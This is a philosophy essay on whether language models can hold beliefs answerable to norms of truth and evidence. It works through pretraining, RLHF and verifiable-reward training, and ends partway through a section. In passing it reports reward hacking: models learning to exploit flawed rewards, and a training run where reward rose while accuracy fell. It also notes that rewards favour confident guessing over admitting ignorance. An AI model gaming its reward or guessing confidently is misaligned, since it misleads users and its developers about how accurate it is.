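# Can language models that were not trained for truth be held to norms of truth and evidence?

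## Belief, its norms, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them factual questions, mostly get true answers, and easily start saying that the model believes what it wrote. Philosophers have reasons to be careful with the word "believes", since many of them hold that belief has a special tie to truth and evidence. On this view, a belief is a mistake if it is false, and a state that never changed in response to evidence would not be a belief. The companies that build language models adjust the weights so that the model predicts text, pleases human raters and passes automatic checks. Each of these targets is related to truth but differs from it, so philosophers dispute whether norms of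 truth and evidence apply to such a system.

### Believing, assuming and imagining

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case or regard it as true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it. The word doesn't imply faith or doubt, as "I believe" often does in everyday English. Most beliefs are mundane, such as that one has a head or that there is a coffee mug on the desk. What a person believes is a proposition, roughly what a sentence expresses, so a German speaker and an English speaker can share the belief that snow is white. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), beliefs usually arise from evidence, are used in further reasoning, and lead to action when combined with desires. For example, someone walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside.

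Regarding something as true is not enough for belief, though. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician assumes that there is one and reasons as if it were so. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) use the word "acceptance" for the general attitude of regarding something as true, which belief shares with assumption and imagination. They argue that these attitudes differ in how people form, revise and drop them. The mathematician adopts her assumption because it is useful to the proof and drops it when she no longer needs it, regardless of whether it is true. When people form and keep beliefs, they respond to evidence and reasoning in ways that tend towards truth, which Shah and Velleman describe as belief being "regulated for truth". This regulation can be loose, and they allow that wishful thinking sometimes influences what people believe, without concluding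 that the results are not beliefs.

They add a second feature, a standard of correctness, which is whatever makes a state of a given kind right or wrong as a state of that kind. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, illustrate it with a daydream. Nothing is wrong with a man's imagining that he is the head chef at a French restaurant when he is not, but if he believes it, his belief is defective simply because it is false. The belief may still do him good, perhaps by giving him confidence in the kitchen, but it remains defective as a belief. Philosophers disagree about where this standard comes from. Some would replace truth with knowledge, and others think that belief's role in guiding action is enough to distinguish it from other states.

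### The truth norm and the evidential norm

According to the truth norm, for any proposition *p*, the belief that *p* is correct if and only if *p* is true. Whiting, in *Should I believe the truth*, calls truth the most obvious candidate for what makes a belief correct. The norm does not require anyone to believe every truth, which would be impossible because some truths are too long and complicated for a human to entertain. Raleigh, in *Belief Norms and Blindspots*, therefore prefers to state the obligation negatively: one ought not to believe *p* if and only if *p* is false.

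Beliefs are also subject to an evidential norm: they should fit one's evidence and change as the evidence changes. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee 1985) gives the classic statement, that an attitude towards a proposition is justified for a person at a time if and only if having it fits the evidence the person has at that time. This covers disbelief and suspended judgment as well as belief. Anyone who has tasted sugar should disbelieve that it is sour, and one should suspend judgment about whether the number of ducks in the world is even, because the evidence favors neither answer.

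A belief that meets one of the two norms usually meets the other, but not always. Suppose Ann reads on the station's departure board that her train leaves at 9:10. The board has always been right before, but today it has a fault, and the train leaves at 9:20. Ben has not looked at any board or timetable, but he believes the train leaves at 9:20 because twenty is his lucky number. Ann's belief fits her evidence but is false, while Ben's is true but unjustified.

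Raleigh thinks both norms can hold in such cases, because the truth norm is for evaluating the belief and the evidential norm is for evaluating the believer, or how she came to believe it. Ann did as she should but was unlucky. A person who wants to believe only truths has to follow her evidence, so trying to meet the truth norm amounts to trying to meet the evidential one. Feldman and Conee would disagree with part of this, since they separate a belief's justification from praise or blame for the person. Their example is a paranoid man who believes, without evidence and because of a desire he cannot control, that someone is spying on him. He does not deserve blame, but his belief is still unjustified. If they are right, a belief can fall short of the evidential norm even when the believer had no choice about holding it.

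Neither norm is about whether a belief would be good for the person who holds it. Feldman and Conee discuss a wife, Sally, who has fairly good evidence that her husband is seeing another woman. She would be better off not believing it, because the belief would end a marriage she has reason to preserve. She therefore has a prudential reason not to believe something that her evidence supports. The case is relevant to language models because much of their training rewards what people like to read.

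### Falling under a norm and meeting it

Hofweber and colleagues use the example of a toaster to distinguish being *arational* from being *irrational*. A toaster is arational, meaning that norms of rationality do not apply to it, so it cannot violate them. Nobody would commend it for consistency just because it has no contradictory beliefs. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational, because the norms apply to her and she violates them.

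The truth norm works in much the same way. People have plenty of false beliefs, and it makes sense to call them mistakes because the norm applies to them too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* compares belief to chess. Anyone who plays chess is bound by its rules, and a hand movement that couldn't be assessed as legal or illegal under those rules wouldn't be a chess move. On this view, a state is a belief because the norm applies to it, whether or not it satisfies the norm.

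For language models, this raises two questions. Do norms of truth and evidence apply to any of a model's states? If they do, does the model meet them? These questions are easy to confuse because the same observation seems to bear on both. When a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle, the error may be a false belief, or it may only be a failure to give the user what he wanted, as when a toaster burns the bread. Whether the date is right or wrong does not settle whether the chatbot has a belief about it. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people learn facts from a dictionary, and learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. A high score on a test of facts is therefore evidence about how well a model would meet the truth norm if the norm applied to it, and weaker evidence that the norm does apply.

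### What each stage of training scores

Developers train a chat model in stages. In each stage, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights to improve a numerical score. The scores differ a good deal between stages, and so does how truth can affect them.

**Pretraining** comes first and uses an enormous collection of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the procedure. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The algorithm then compares this with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

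loss = −Σ log *p*(actual token | all the tokens before it)

The actual token adds about 0.1 to the loss (in natural logarithms) if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The loss is the sum of only these amounts, one for each token.

This objective rewards a model for matching its training text, including the errors. Suppose that ten passages in the text begin "The capital of Australia is", and that seven continue with "Canberra" and three, wrongly, with "Sydney". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of *q* and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss is −(0.7 log *q* + 0.3 log(1 − *q*)). The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when *q* is 0.7. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39.

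Likely continuations of a text are often true, but only because people often write what is true. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears of it for a while. During that time, "Warsaw" is a false answer when someone asks for Poland's capital, but it is still the best prediction of what people will write.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that certain pretrained models produce falsehoods at some minimum rate even when their training data contain no errors. The result applies to models whose probabilities are calibrated, which means roughly that they match how often things occur. It covers arbitrary facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, that can't be inferred from the rest of the data. Provided that no single fact is too probable, the chance of generating a falsehood is close to the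 share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of them do, the model will be wrong about a fifth of the time. The proof gives no reason to expect such errors about facts that appear repeatedly, or about arithmetic.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example conversations, a step called **supervised fine-tuning**. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, as the formula in the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) shows for a model that reads documents. Only the texts to imitate are different. Truth comes into this training through the choice of examples, which can be several steps removed from any human author. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a complete training recipe from Amazon, uses about nine million examples from 17 public datasets. Other language models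 wrote the responses in several of those datasets.

The remaining stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and each answer receives a number, called a reward, that determines how the weights change. The reward can be based on almost anything. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists human preference scores, task-specific measures, penalties for breaking constraints, and automated checks.

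**Reinforcement learning from human feedback**, or RLHF, takes its reward from people's preferences. Reviewers see pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a reviewer would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about an 88 percent chance that the reviewer would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains a popular shortcut called direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains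 the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

This stage scores answers by predicted approval, which can depend partly on truth. Hofweber and colleagues list truthfulness among the qualities raters may reward, along with helpfulness, concision and elegance, and some developers explicitly ask raters to reward honesty. Williams sees an important difference from pretraining, since an answer can now lose reward *because* it is false. But that happens only when the rater notices, and a confident error that the rater takes for a fact gets the same reward as the fact would have. Approval is therefore a proxy objective, a measurable target that usually goes with what the developers want but is not the same thing.

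The newest of the main methods replaces the human judge with a program. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts preference tuning, which teaches taste using a learned judge, with **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, which uses a unit test or a comparison with a known answer instead. In the Amazon recipe, a program checks the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against a stored one, typically a few characters long. For programming problems, it runs the model's code on up to 50 tests and gives a reward of 1 if the code passes them all and 0 otherwise.

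Truth enters training most directly here, provided the stored answers are right. But these rewards resemble the truth norm much more than the evidential one. The check on a mathematical answer covers only the end result, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and Ben would do better than Ann. Guessing also beats admitting ignorance. If a right answer gets 1 and everything else gets 0, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right averages 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0 even when the evidence calls for suspending judgment. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such incentives, both in training and in the tests developers use to compare models, help explain why models still produce plausible falsehoods.

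A program can also verify things unrelated to truth. In another stage of the Amazon recipe, programs check whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs or uses the word "therefore" exactly once, and a false answer can pass as easily as a true one. The program may also check the wrong thing. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Current training recipes combine all of these methods. Chang and colleagues start with supervised fine-tuning, then train on mathematics, science questions and programming with checkable answers, then on following instructions and using tools, and finally use RLHF for the open-ended qualities that no program can check. They chose this order largely because a model can learn to exploit a flawed reward, a risk they consider greatest when the reward is based on human preference. The last stage raised the model's win rate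 on a creative-writing test from 38.6 to 53.0 percent, which may be a valuable improvement but is not one in accuracy.

On a widely held view, a belief is correct only if it is true, and nothing is a belief unless it is regulated for truth or responds to evidence. The scores used to train a language model measure how likely a text is, whether raters approve of an output, and whether it matches a stored answer or passes a test. Truth affects those scores through what people happened to write, what raters noticed and what the checks covered. Perhaps no state formed in this way falls under the truth norm or the evidential norm, in which case the model is arational and its false statements express no mistaken beliefs. Or perhaps some of its states do, however they came about, and then it makes sense to ask how often the model believes what is false or disregards its evidence.

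## What it means to say that belief aims at truth

Philosophers who think that truth is essential to belief often say that belief "aims at truth". The phrase comes from Bernard Williams's 1970 essay *Deciding to believe*, which is about plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining or that the substance in front of you is salt. Beliefs are not agents and have no aims, so the phrase makes little sense if taken literally. Philosophers have explained it in several ways, which differ in what a system must be like for its states to fall under a norm of truth.

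According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams meant three things by saying that belief aims at truth. First, people assess beliefs, unlike other psychological states, as true or false. Second, to believe *p* is to believe that *p* is true. Third, someone who says "I believe that *p*" is normally making a qualified claim that *p* is true. Williams thought this connection with truth explained why nobody can believe something just by deciding to. If someone could acquire beliefs at will, she could do so whether or not they were true, and it is unclear how she could then seriously think of them as beliefs.

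To fit Bernard Williams's description of belief, a system would need psychological states that are true or false and that it could not adopt at will. But Williams was describing people, who obviously have psychological states, so his description doesn't help much with a system that may not have them. It also doesn't distinguish belief very well from other states. As David Velleman pointed out, a person who desires something desires it to be true. Later philosophers have therefore looked for a feature that belief has and that desire, assumption and imagination lack.

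### The aim as an intention or a function

Velleman's first answer, in a 2000 essay, starts from acceptance, the general attitude of treating something as true. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a set of teaching notes, explains that on his definition a person accepts *p* if she is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires and wishes if *p* were true. Imagination can also dispose people to act this way. A child pretending to be an elephant wants a drink, so she moves her arm (her trunk) towards a chair (her pail of water). Velleman thinks that explaining this by a belief about how elephants drink and a desire to behave like one makes her far too detached, because children at play enter into the story.

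If pretending can move someone to act just as believing does, something else must distinguish them. Velleman argues that it is the aim of the acceptance. To believe *p* is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. A juror weighing testimony may consciously intend this. But most beliefs arise automatically, for instance through perception, and then the aim belongs to a cognitive system in the believer that natural selection, education or training has designed to accept only truths.

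Other philosophers explain belief's aim by intentions alone or by functions alone. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen defended an intention account in 2006 and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared believing to concealing. Putting a key under a mat is concealing it only if the goal is to keep someone from finding it. Similarly, an attitude is a belief because the person has the goal of keeping it only if it is true. To have beliefs in this sense, a system would need goals about its own attitudes, which is a demanding requirement.

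Function accounts are less demanding. Alexander Bird places the goal below the level of the believer, and Conor McHugh has suggested that a true belief is good in the sense that it does what beliefs are for. On a common definition, associated with Ruth Millikan, a thing's function is the effect for which selection kept it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump blood because that is why animals have hearts. *There Are No Norms of Belief* (Papineau 2013) uses this definition and adds that the selection need not be genetic. It can also happen during an individual's development, so a belief about a football team's fixtures can have a function although no gene produced it.

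On a historical definition, two systems that are exactly alike today can differ in whether they have beliefs. The teaching notes credit Rosen with the example of a world that came into existence 15 years ago with its inhabitants already in place. The inhabitants seem to have beliefs, yet nothing designed their cognitive systems to accept truths. Defenders of the definition can insist that these people have no beliefs, but that is hard to accept.

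Rosen also argues that aiming at truth is not enough to make an attitude a belief. In the example, a history teacher tells her students to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. A student who does so intends to imagine only what really happened, but he is still imagining. Velleman could reply that the student is forming mental pictures without accepting anything.

Human minds also have mechanisms that seem designed to produce certain errors. People may tend to see predators that are not there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator, and to overestimate their own popularity. Velleman accepts that the results are beliefs. He requires only that truth-seeking mechanisms also regulate them, and notes that they do respond, imperfectly, to signs of the truth. José Zalabardo thinks even this requirement is too strong. He says that if psychologists discovered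 that nothing regulated our beliefs for truth, we would conclude that our beliefs were badly regulated, not that we had none. McHugh and Whiting point out in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief* that this requires us to imagine attitudes that guide behavior just as beliefs do but are not influenced by any truth-directed process. It is doubtful that anyone has clear intuitions about such a strange case.

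Velleman considers some alternatives to truth as the aim of belief. If belief aimed at practical success, there would be nothing wrong with a false belief that worked well. If it aimed at knowledge, there would be nothing right about a belief that was true by luck, such as Ben's belief about his train. If belief aims at truth, there is something wrong with the useful false belief and something right about the lucky true one, as we would expect.

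Even so, an aim or function may not create any obligation. McHugh and Whiting observe that a nuclear bomb can be good, in the sense that it does what it is for, without this giving anyone a reason to acquire one. They also point out that a weather forecast can give someone a reason not to believe that tomorrow will be sunny even if she has no interest in tomorrow's weather. If that reason came from an aim of believing the truth about the weather, she would not have it, because she has no such aim.

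### Owens's objection from guessing

Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, argues that the truth aim explains guessing but not believing. Both are correct if true, but only guessing is a purposeful activity. The main difficulty with the view that belief has an aim is that people can weigh their real aims against one another. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Aims and Exclusivity*, gives the example of wanting to run five kilometers in the evening and to finish writing a section before bed. Each aim limits what she does about the other. If believing had an aim in this sense, a person could weigh believing truly against being happy and sometimes settle on the happier belief, which nobody seems able to do.

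Steglich-Petersen replies in *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again* (2017) that people do weigh the truth aim, but before they look into a question. A person may consider whether the question is worth the effort, or whether she would rather not know the answer, and decide to form no belief about it. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof answer in *Another Defence of Owens's Exclusivity Objection to Beliefs Having Aims* that she has not weighed the truth aim, because it requires only that any beliefs people form be true. Someone still deciding whether to consider a question has not yet adopted the aim of answering it truly.

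Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof seem to have the stronger argument, but this exchange mainly concerns intentions. A person's visual system has a function even though the person doesn't weigh it against their plans. The comparison with guessing raises a separate problem for identifying beliefs by their aim. If guesses also aim at truth, then finding that a system aims at true answers would not show that it believes them. Language models might aim at true answers without believing them, because rewarding right answers also rewards good guesses.

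### Transparency and the teleologist's dilemma

Shah and Velleman gave up the idea that an aim explains why beliefs are correct when true. They argued that an aim would explain this if every believer intended to accept only truths, because a false belief would then fail by the believer's own standard. But many beliefs come from perception and other automatic processes, so "aiming" has to include regulation by any mechanism that tracks the truth. The fact that a mechanism regulates an attitude in a certain way does not imply that the attitude *ought* to turn out that way. They concluded that the concept of belief has two independent parts: a belief is an acceptance regulated for truth, and it is correct if and only if it is true.

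Their argument for the second part relies on what they call **transparency**. When someone asks herself whether to believe that *p*, that question gives way to the question whether *p*. In their example, a president asserts that Iraq is harboring weapons of mass destruction. A listener who wonders, "Should I believe that?" finds herself considering whether Iraq has the weapons. Assuming and imagining are different, because finding out whether *p* is true does not settle whether to assume or imagine it.

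Shah and Velleman defend the claim that belief aims at truth against an apparent counterexample, Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that it is in a person's interest to believe in God, whatever the evidence. Shah and Velleman reply that a person can accept this argument without believing in God. The argument gives her only a reason to do things that might lead her to believe, as Pascal recognized.

Shah used transparency to construct what he called the **teleologist's dilemma**. It concerns how strong regulation for truth has to be if it is all that distinguishes belief from other kinds of acceptance.

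- If it must be strict, so that only evidence can influence a belief, then a mother who thinks her son is innocent partly because she wants him to be does not believe it. But wishful thinking clearly does produce beliefs.
- If it can be loose, so that wishes may influence a belief alongside evidence, then it is unclear why wishes drop out when people deliberate. Someone considering whether to believe that *p* should be able to count the pleasantness of believing it as one consideration among others.

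Shah and Velleman choose loose regulation and use the standard of correctness to explain transparency. A person who asks whether to *believe* something is using the concept of belief, and since that concept includes the standard, she is committed to considering only whether the proposition is true. Wishful thinking happens without the person using the concept. The mother never asks herself whether to believe in her son's innocence for the sake of comfort, so her wish can influence her without her noticing.

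Critics doubt that a norm can explain why people deliberating about whether to believe something consider only whether it is true. McHugh and Whiting describe one objection, that people can knowingly violate norms they accept. A person may think that she ought to assert only truths and still tell a lie to make someone happy, so it is unclear why accepting a truth norm for belief would make it impossible to deliberate about anything else. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The Transparent Failure of Norms to Keep Up Standards of Belief*, add that the plausible version of the norm only permits people to believe what is true. Someone who concludes that *p* is true has learned that she may believe it, but she could still ask whether believing it would be painful or disloyal. Shah and Velleman agree that the norm is a permission. They say that a person who deliberates about whether to believe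 *p* is committed to forming the belief if it would be correct, but this commitment seems to come from deliberating and not from the norm.

Steglich-Petersen (2013), in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, offers an explanation that does not need the concept of belief. Nobody can do something to further an aim while aware that it will not further it. A person trying to find out whether *p* is true therefore can't settle the matter on grounds she knows are irrelevant. He argues that people who ask what to believe are usually asking what is true. His example is Bob, who reads one forecast of sun on the Costa Brava and another of clouds and says, "Now I wonder what to believe!" Bob is wondering about the weather. But when Bob asks whether it might be good for him to believe in an afterlife, he is asking about belief, and that question does not immediately become one about the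 afterlife.

Steglich-Petersen's explanation seems simpler, and if he is right, transparency is weak evidence for a truth norm. His explanation would still be compatible with the other half of Shah and Velleman's account, that beliefs are at least loosely regulated for truth.

### When a state can be held to the truth norm

Shah and Velleman also say when we can legitimately apply the truth norm to someone else's state. They reason that respect for persons normally leads us to hold people to the standards they apply to themselves. If a woman says that she is only assuming something, we don't accuse her of a mistake when it turns out to be false. But this deference has limits. They describe a man who says he believes his cough is nothing serious and goes out lightly dressed in the cold, but keeps taking his temperature and reading about lung cancer. An observer may reasonably doubt that he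 believes what he says he believes.

Often the person has made no decision to defer to, because her perceptual and cognitive systems regulate the state without her. In that case, Shah and Velleman defer to how her mind treats the state. If her mind regulates it for truth, it is *as if* she were holding it to the truth norm herself. This gives them an **application condition**: one may classify a state as a belief, and so hold it to the truth norm, only if the state is in fact regulated for truth to some extent.

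They compare the condition with the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, under which an interpreter has to treat people as believing mostly truths. Their condition is weaker, since a believer can be wrong about most things as long as we do not judge her by "a standard of correctness that [s]he has no disposition to meet".

The condition is therefore about how a state changes, and accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting it. An astrologer's beliefs can be mostly false even if she gives some of them up when the evidence against them is plain. Someone may assume something true for the sake of argument, but she would have kept the assumption even if it were false. Shah and Velleman do not say how much regulation is enough. Steglich-Petersen suggests a minimum when he says that it would be difficult to regard an attitude as a belief if it resisted even obvious evidence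 that it was false.

The system does not need to understand any of this. Toddlers and animals have no concept of belief or of a reliable method, but they have states that respond to evidence, and Shah and Velleman count these states as beliefs held "unwittingly." A person must have many beliefs before she can have the concept of belief, because she can't think of an attitude as regulated for truth unless she already believes that some methods lead to the truth. Requiring believers to commit themselves to a truth norm would exclude toddlers, so Shah and Velleman hold that the person who attributes the belief makes the commitment instead.

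Shah and Velleman also argue that attributing a belief is not purely a matter of describing facts. On their **expressivist** reading, to call a state correct only if true is to adopt an attitude towards it, which includes being disposed to criticize it when it is false. Suppose a philosopher has long thought of a colleague as an adversary. The thought has survived some opportunities to disprove it, but it also spurs him on in his work. Shah and Velleman think that no further fact would settle whether this is a belief or a useful fantasy, and that he has to decide whether to hold the thought to the standard of truth. On this view, psychologists who study "belief formation" are studying real states, namely acceptances regulated for truth. People add the norm when they treat those acceptances as beliefs.

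Even Shah later gave up this reading and came to think that there are facts about correctness, according to the teaching notes *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011). The choice between the two views affects what research could show about a language model. If Shah and Velleman's original reading is right, experiments could establish that a model has acceptances regulated for truth, but people would still have to decide whether to hold those states to the truth norm. On Shah's later view, there would also be facts about correctness to discover.

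Shah and Velleman consider a brain in a vat, which receives artificial signals in place of ordinary experience. Its methods do not lead to the truth about the world outside, and if acceptance requires a disposition to behave in certain ways, it may not accept anything. They answer that it has a counterpart of acceptance, regulated in something like the usual way for a vat-world counterpart of truth. They conclude that it has the equivalent of beliefs by its own standards, but they do not say that it has beliefs by ours, and they seem content to leave its mental life somewhat obscure. Their answer is of limited use for judging a system with unusual access to the world, because they do not say how different the access must be before we should speak of counterparts.

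Another objection is that the standard for belief should be epistemic rationality rather than truth. A belief would then be correct if the believer reached it by good methods, and nobody would have to assume that those methods lead to the truth. Shah and Velleman reply that good methods have too little in common. People accept the Pythagorean theorem because of a proof, tomorrow's sunrise because of past sunrises, and a diagnosis because of medical tests. If the methods themselves were the standard, each kind of subject would have its own standard, and there would be no single concept of belief. One could say that each belief must be reached by the methods *relevant* to it, but the obvious meaning of "relevant" here is "relevant to whether the belief is true", so the standard would again depend on truth.

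### Norms as part of what belief is

Ralph Wedgwood and Paul Boghossian explain belief's connection to truth more through norms than through aims or mechanisms. Boghossian holds that anyone who understands the concept of belief understands that beliefs ought to be true. Wedgwood holds that the truth norm is part of the nature of belief itself, much as rules constitute a game. He takes this norm to be fundamental and derives norms of rationality and knowledge from it.

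Wedgwood also has an argument that does not depend on the comparison with games, and McHugh and Whiting present a version of it. To have beliefs, a person must have some dispositions to form and revise them rationally, such as a disposition to infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". She doesn't need any irrational dispositions, because a perfectly rational being could have beliefs. The dispositions essential to belief are therefore rational ones, and describing them requires the idea of rationality. Wedgwood thinks a list of good forms of reasoning could not replace that idea, because reasoning that is normally good has exceptions. It is usually reasonable to conclude that a wall is red because it looks red, but not if you know that a red lamp is shining on it. A full list would have to include the condition "unless something defeats the inference", and he regards defeat as a normative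 notion.

Wedgwood's argument gives a useful test for belief even if its conclusion about norms is wrong. If a system has no rational dispositions involving a state, then being in that state does not amount to believing anything. Whether these dispositions are "normative" in some deep sense is a further question. McHugh and Whiting note that someone could accept the argument and still hold that norms reduce to ordinary facts.

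Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, argues that it is a mistake to make any normative property, including an aim or a function, a necessary condition for belief. A soccer player is offside partly because of where he is standing and partly because of the rules, whereas water is boiling entirely because of its physical condition. Schnurr finds it more appealing to think of belief as like boiling. She still thinks there are strong norms for belief, but she thinks the nature of the mind is the wrong place to look for them.

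### Belief without a norm or an aim

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that truth is a norm for belief. They accept that a true belief is "correct" but think the word only sorts beliefs into true and false. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof mention a similar standard, the rules of Sudoku, under which a number can be incorrect although nobody has violated a duty.

Glüer and Wikforss also argue that a truth norm could not guide anyone. Suppose the norm is that one may believe *p* if and only if *p* is true. To apply it to the belief that it is raining, a person must first determine whether it is raining. By then she already has a belief about the rain, so the norm cannot guide her in forming it. Boghossian and Wedgwood reply that the norm guides people indirectly, through rules such as believing only what the evidence supports. This seems right, and even Papineau, who opposes truth norms, agrees.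 Someone who wants to avoid error can follow the advice to consult experts without first knowing what is true.

Papineau's own objection is that true beliefs matter only when we have a moral or personal reason to want them. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, and a soccer fan has personal reasons to know when his team is playing. But he says there is nothing wrong with a false belief about the kings of ancient Assyria that affects nobody. He also describes John, who has an untreatable cancer but feels well, believes he is healthy and doesn't get tested. His belief spares him distress and makes no practical difference to anyone, and Papineau thinks John has done nothing wrong. Calling the belief "unjustified" doesn't imply that John ought not to hold it, just as calling a chess move the best one doesn't imply that a player ought to make it if she doesn't care about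 winning and her opponent would be badly upset.

Papineau can still explain why people respond to evidence. Desires function to bring about particular results, such as getting food. Beliefs function to help whatever desires are active select actions that will satisfy them, and they can do this only by carrying information about the world. Evolution therefore made people match their beliefs to their evidence. They may be unable to do otherwise, but that does not mean they ought to do it. People cannot stop themselves from blinking when something flies at their eyes, but it would be odd to say that they ought to blink if they had bet money on not blinking.

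Papineau imagines a community of "schmelievers" to show that norms are dispensable. Their states have the function of tracking truth, arise from perception and guide action exactly as beliefs do. But schmelievers have no general rule that these states should be true, and are not sensitive to one. They can take care to be accurate when a moral or personal reason requires it. Otherwise, Papineau says, they do nothing wrong by being mistaken.

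A defender of the truth norm could agree that John deserves no blame and still call his belief a mistake, as Shah and Velleman would. Papineau has no objection to that if "mistake" just means that the belief is false. He and the normativists disagree about whether a false belief is always a reason for criticism. The normativists mostly appeal to our habit of criticizing beliefs, but Papineau is right that the habit alone cannot show that the criticism is deserved.

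Fileva (2018), in *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?*, disputes the claim that belief aims at truth, rather than the claim that truth is its norm. She imagines that she is gravely ill and comes to believe she will recover, partly because she wants to and partly because she thinks optimism will improve her chances. If this belief aims at anything, it aims at recovery. She also believes, without enough evidence to prove it, that there is something good in every human being. Fileva regards both beliefs as rationally permissible, though a perfectly rational person might not have them.

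Evidence still limits what she can rationally believe. She may believe that she *will* recover, but she cannot rationally believe that she already *has* recovered if the evidence clearly shows that she is still ill. Fileva compares evidence to the law. Someone who goes for a walk to enjoy the weather stays within the law without also aiming to do something legal. In the same way, evidence can constrain a belief without giving it the aim of being true.

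Those who think belief aims at truth can respond that she does not believe she will recover, or that the belief is defective even if it is good for her to have it. Fileva answers that pretending to believe it would be unlikely to lift the woman's mood so much, and that calling the belief irrational sets the standard too high. Fileva's cases are effective against accounts on which evidence alone must produce a belief, but less effective against Shah and Velleman, who already allow wishes to influence beliefs. The woman's belief would also meet their application condition, since it would presumably give way to clear enough evidence. Fileva's idea of a constraint is closer to the work of Grace Helton and Carolina Flores, who focus on the capacity to respond to evidence.

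### What each account would require of a language model

The table lists what researchers could look for in a language model under each account. A high score on a test of facts would not satisfy any of the accounts, because each depends on what kind of state underlies the answers, how that state changes or what it is for.

| Account | What it requires | What would have to be found in a language model |
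|---|---|---|
| Bernard Williams | A psychological state that is true or false and that nobody can adopt at will | Psychological states, and statements that really claim something to be true |
| Steglich-Petersen (2006) | A goal of keeping an attitude only if it is true | Goals concerning the model's own attitudes |
| Function accounts (Bird, McHugh) | A cognitive system with the function of regulating attitudes for truth | A mechanism that training kept *because* it made the model's states true |
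| Velleman (2000) | Acceptance with a truth aim, through either an intention or a function | States that the model treats as true, together with such a goal or mechanism |
| Shah and Velleman | Acceptance regulated for truth to some extent, to which people then apply the truth norm | States that the model treats as true and that tend to change when they are false; no concept of belief is needed |
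| Wedgwood | A state that is subject to the truth norm and involves some rational dispositions | Dispositions to reason well with the state, such as dropping a conclusion when something undermines it |
| Glüer and Wikforss | Holding something true, with "correct" as a mere label for true beliefs | States of holding something true; no obligation would follow |
| Papineau | A state with the function of carrying information that guides action | States with that function; errors would matter only for moral, personal or aesthetic reasons |
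| Fileva | A state that evidence constrains, whatever its aim | States that clear contrary evidence rules out, even if other influences helped to produce them |

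## The argument that a training objective other than truth rules out belief

Function accounts of belief make belief depend on what a state is for, so they look especially unfavorable to language models. Building on this idea, Hofweber and colleagues argue that a purely pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, has no beliefs and is therefore arational, like a toaster. But they think chatbots might well have beliefs.

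Their argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A belief has truth as its standard of correctness.
2. When a system acquires a state through training, the purpose of the training determines that state's standard of correctness.
3. The purpose of pretraining is to match a body of text.
4. So a state of a purely pretrained model is correct to the extent that it helps the model match the text, whether or not it is true.
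5. So no state of a purely pretrained model is a belief.

Hofweber and colleagues grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the model's internal states represent the world. Many people would expect this to show that the model has beliefs. Text describes the world, so a model that represents it should predict text better, and a detailed representation of the world sounds much like a set of beliefs.

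On their view it is not enough, because the representation could do its job without being true. Suppose a model learns from guidebooks that describe walks through a city, and forms an internal map on which all the streets are straight. Two of the streets actually bend, but no guidebook mentions it. The map with straight streets is simpler than an accurate map and predicts the guidebooks just as well. A tourist who believed that all the streets were straight would be wrong, even if she never walked down either of the two that bend. The model's map is false too, but it meets the standard set by pretraining, which is to predict the text well.

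### Three ways a model could come to have beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways a model's states could come to have truth as their standard. One is fine-tuning for truthfulness, which can give a model the function of producing true text. If the model also has internal representations that cause the text in the right way, those representations share in that function. Hofweber and colleagues count RLHF as training of this kind, so their argument allows that most of the chatbots people use could have beliefs.

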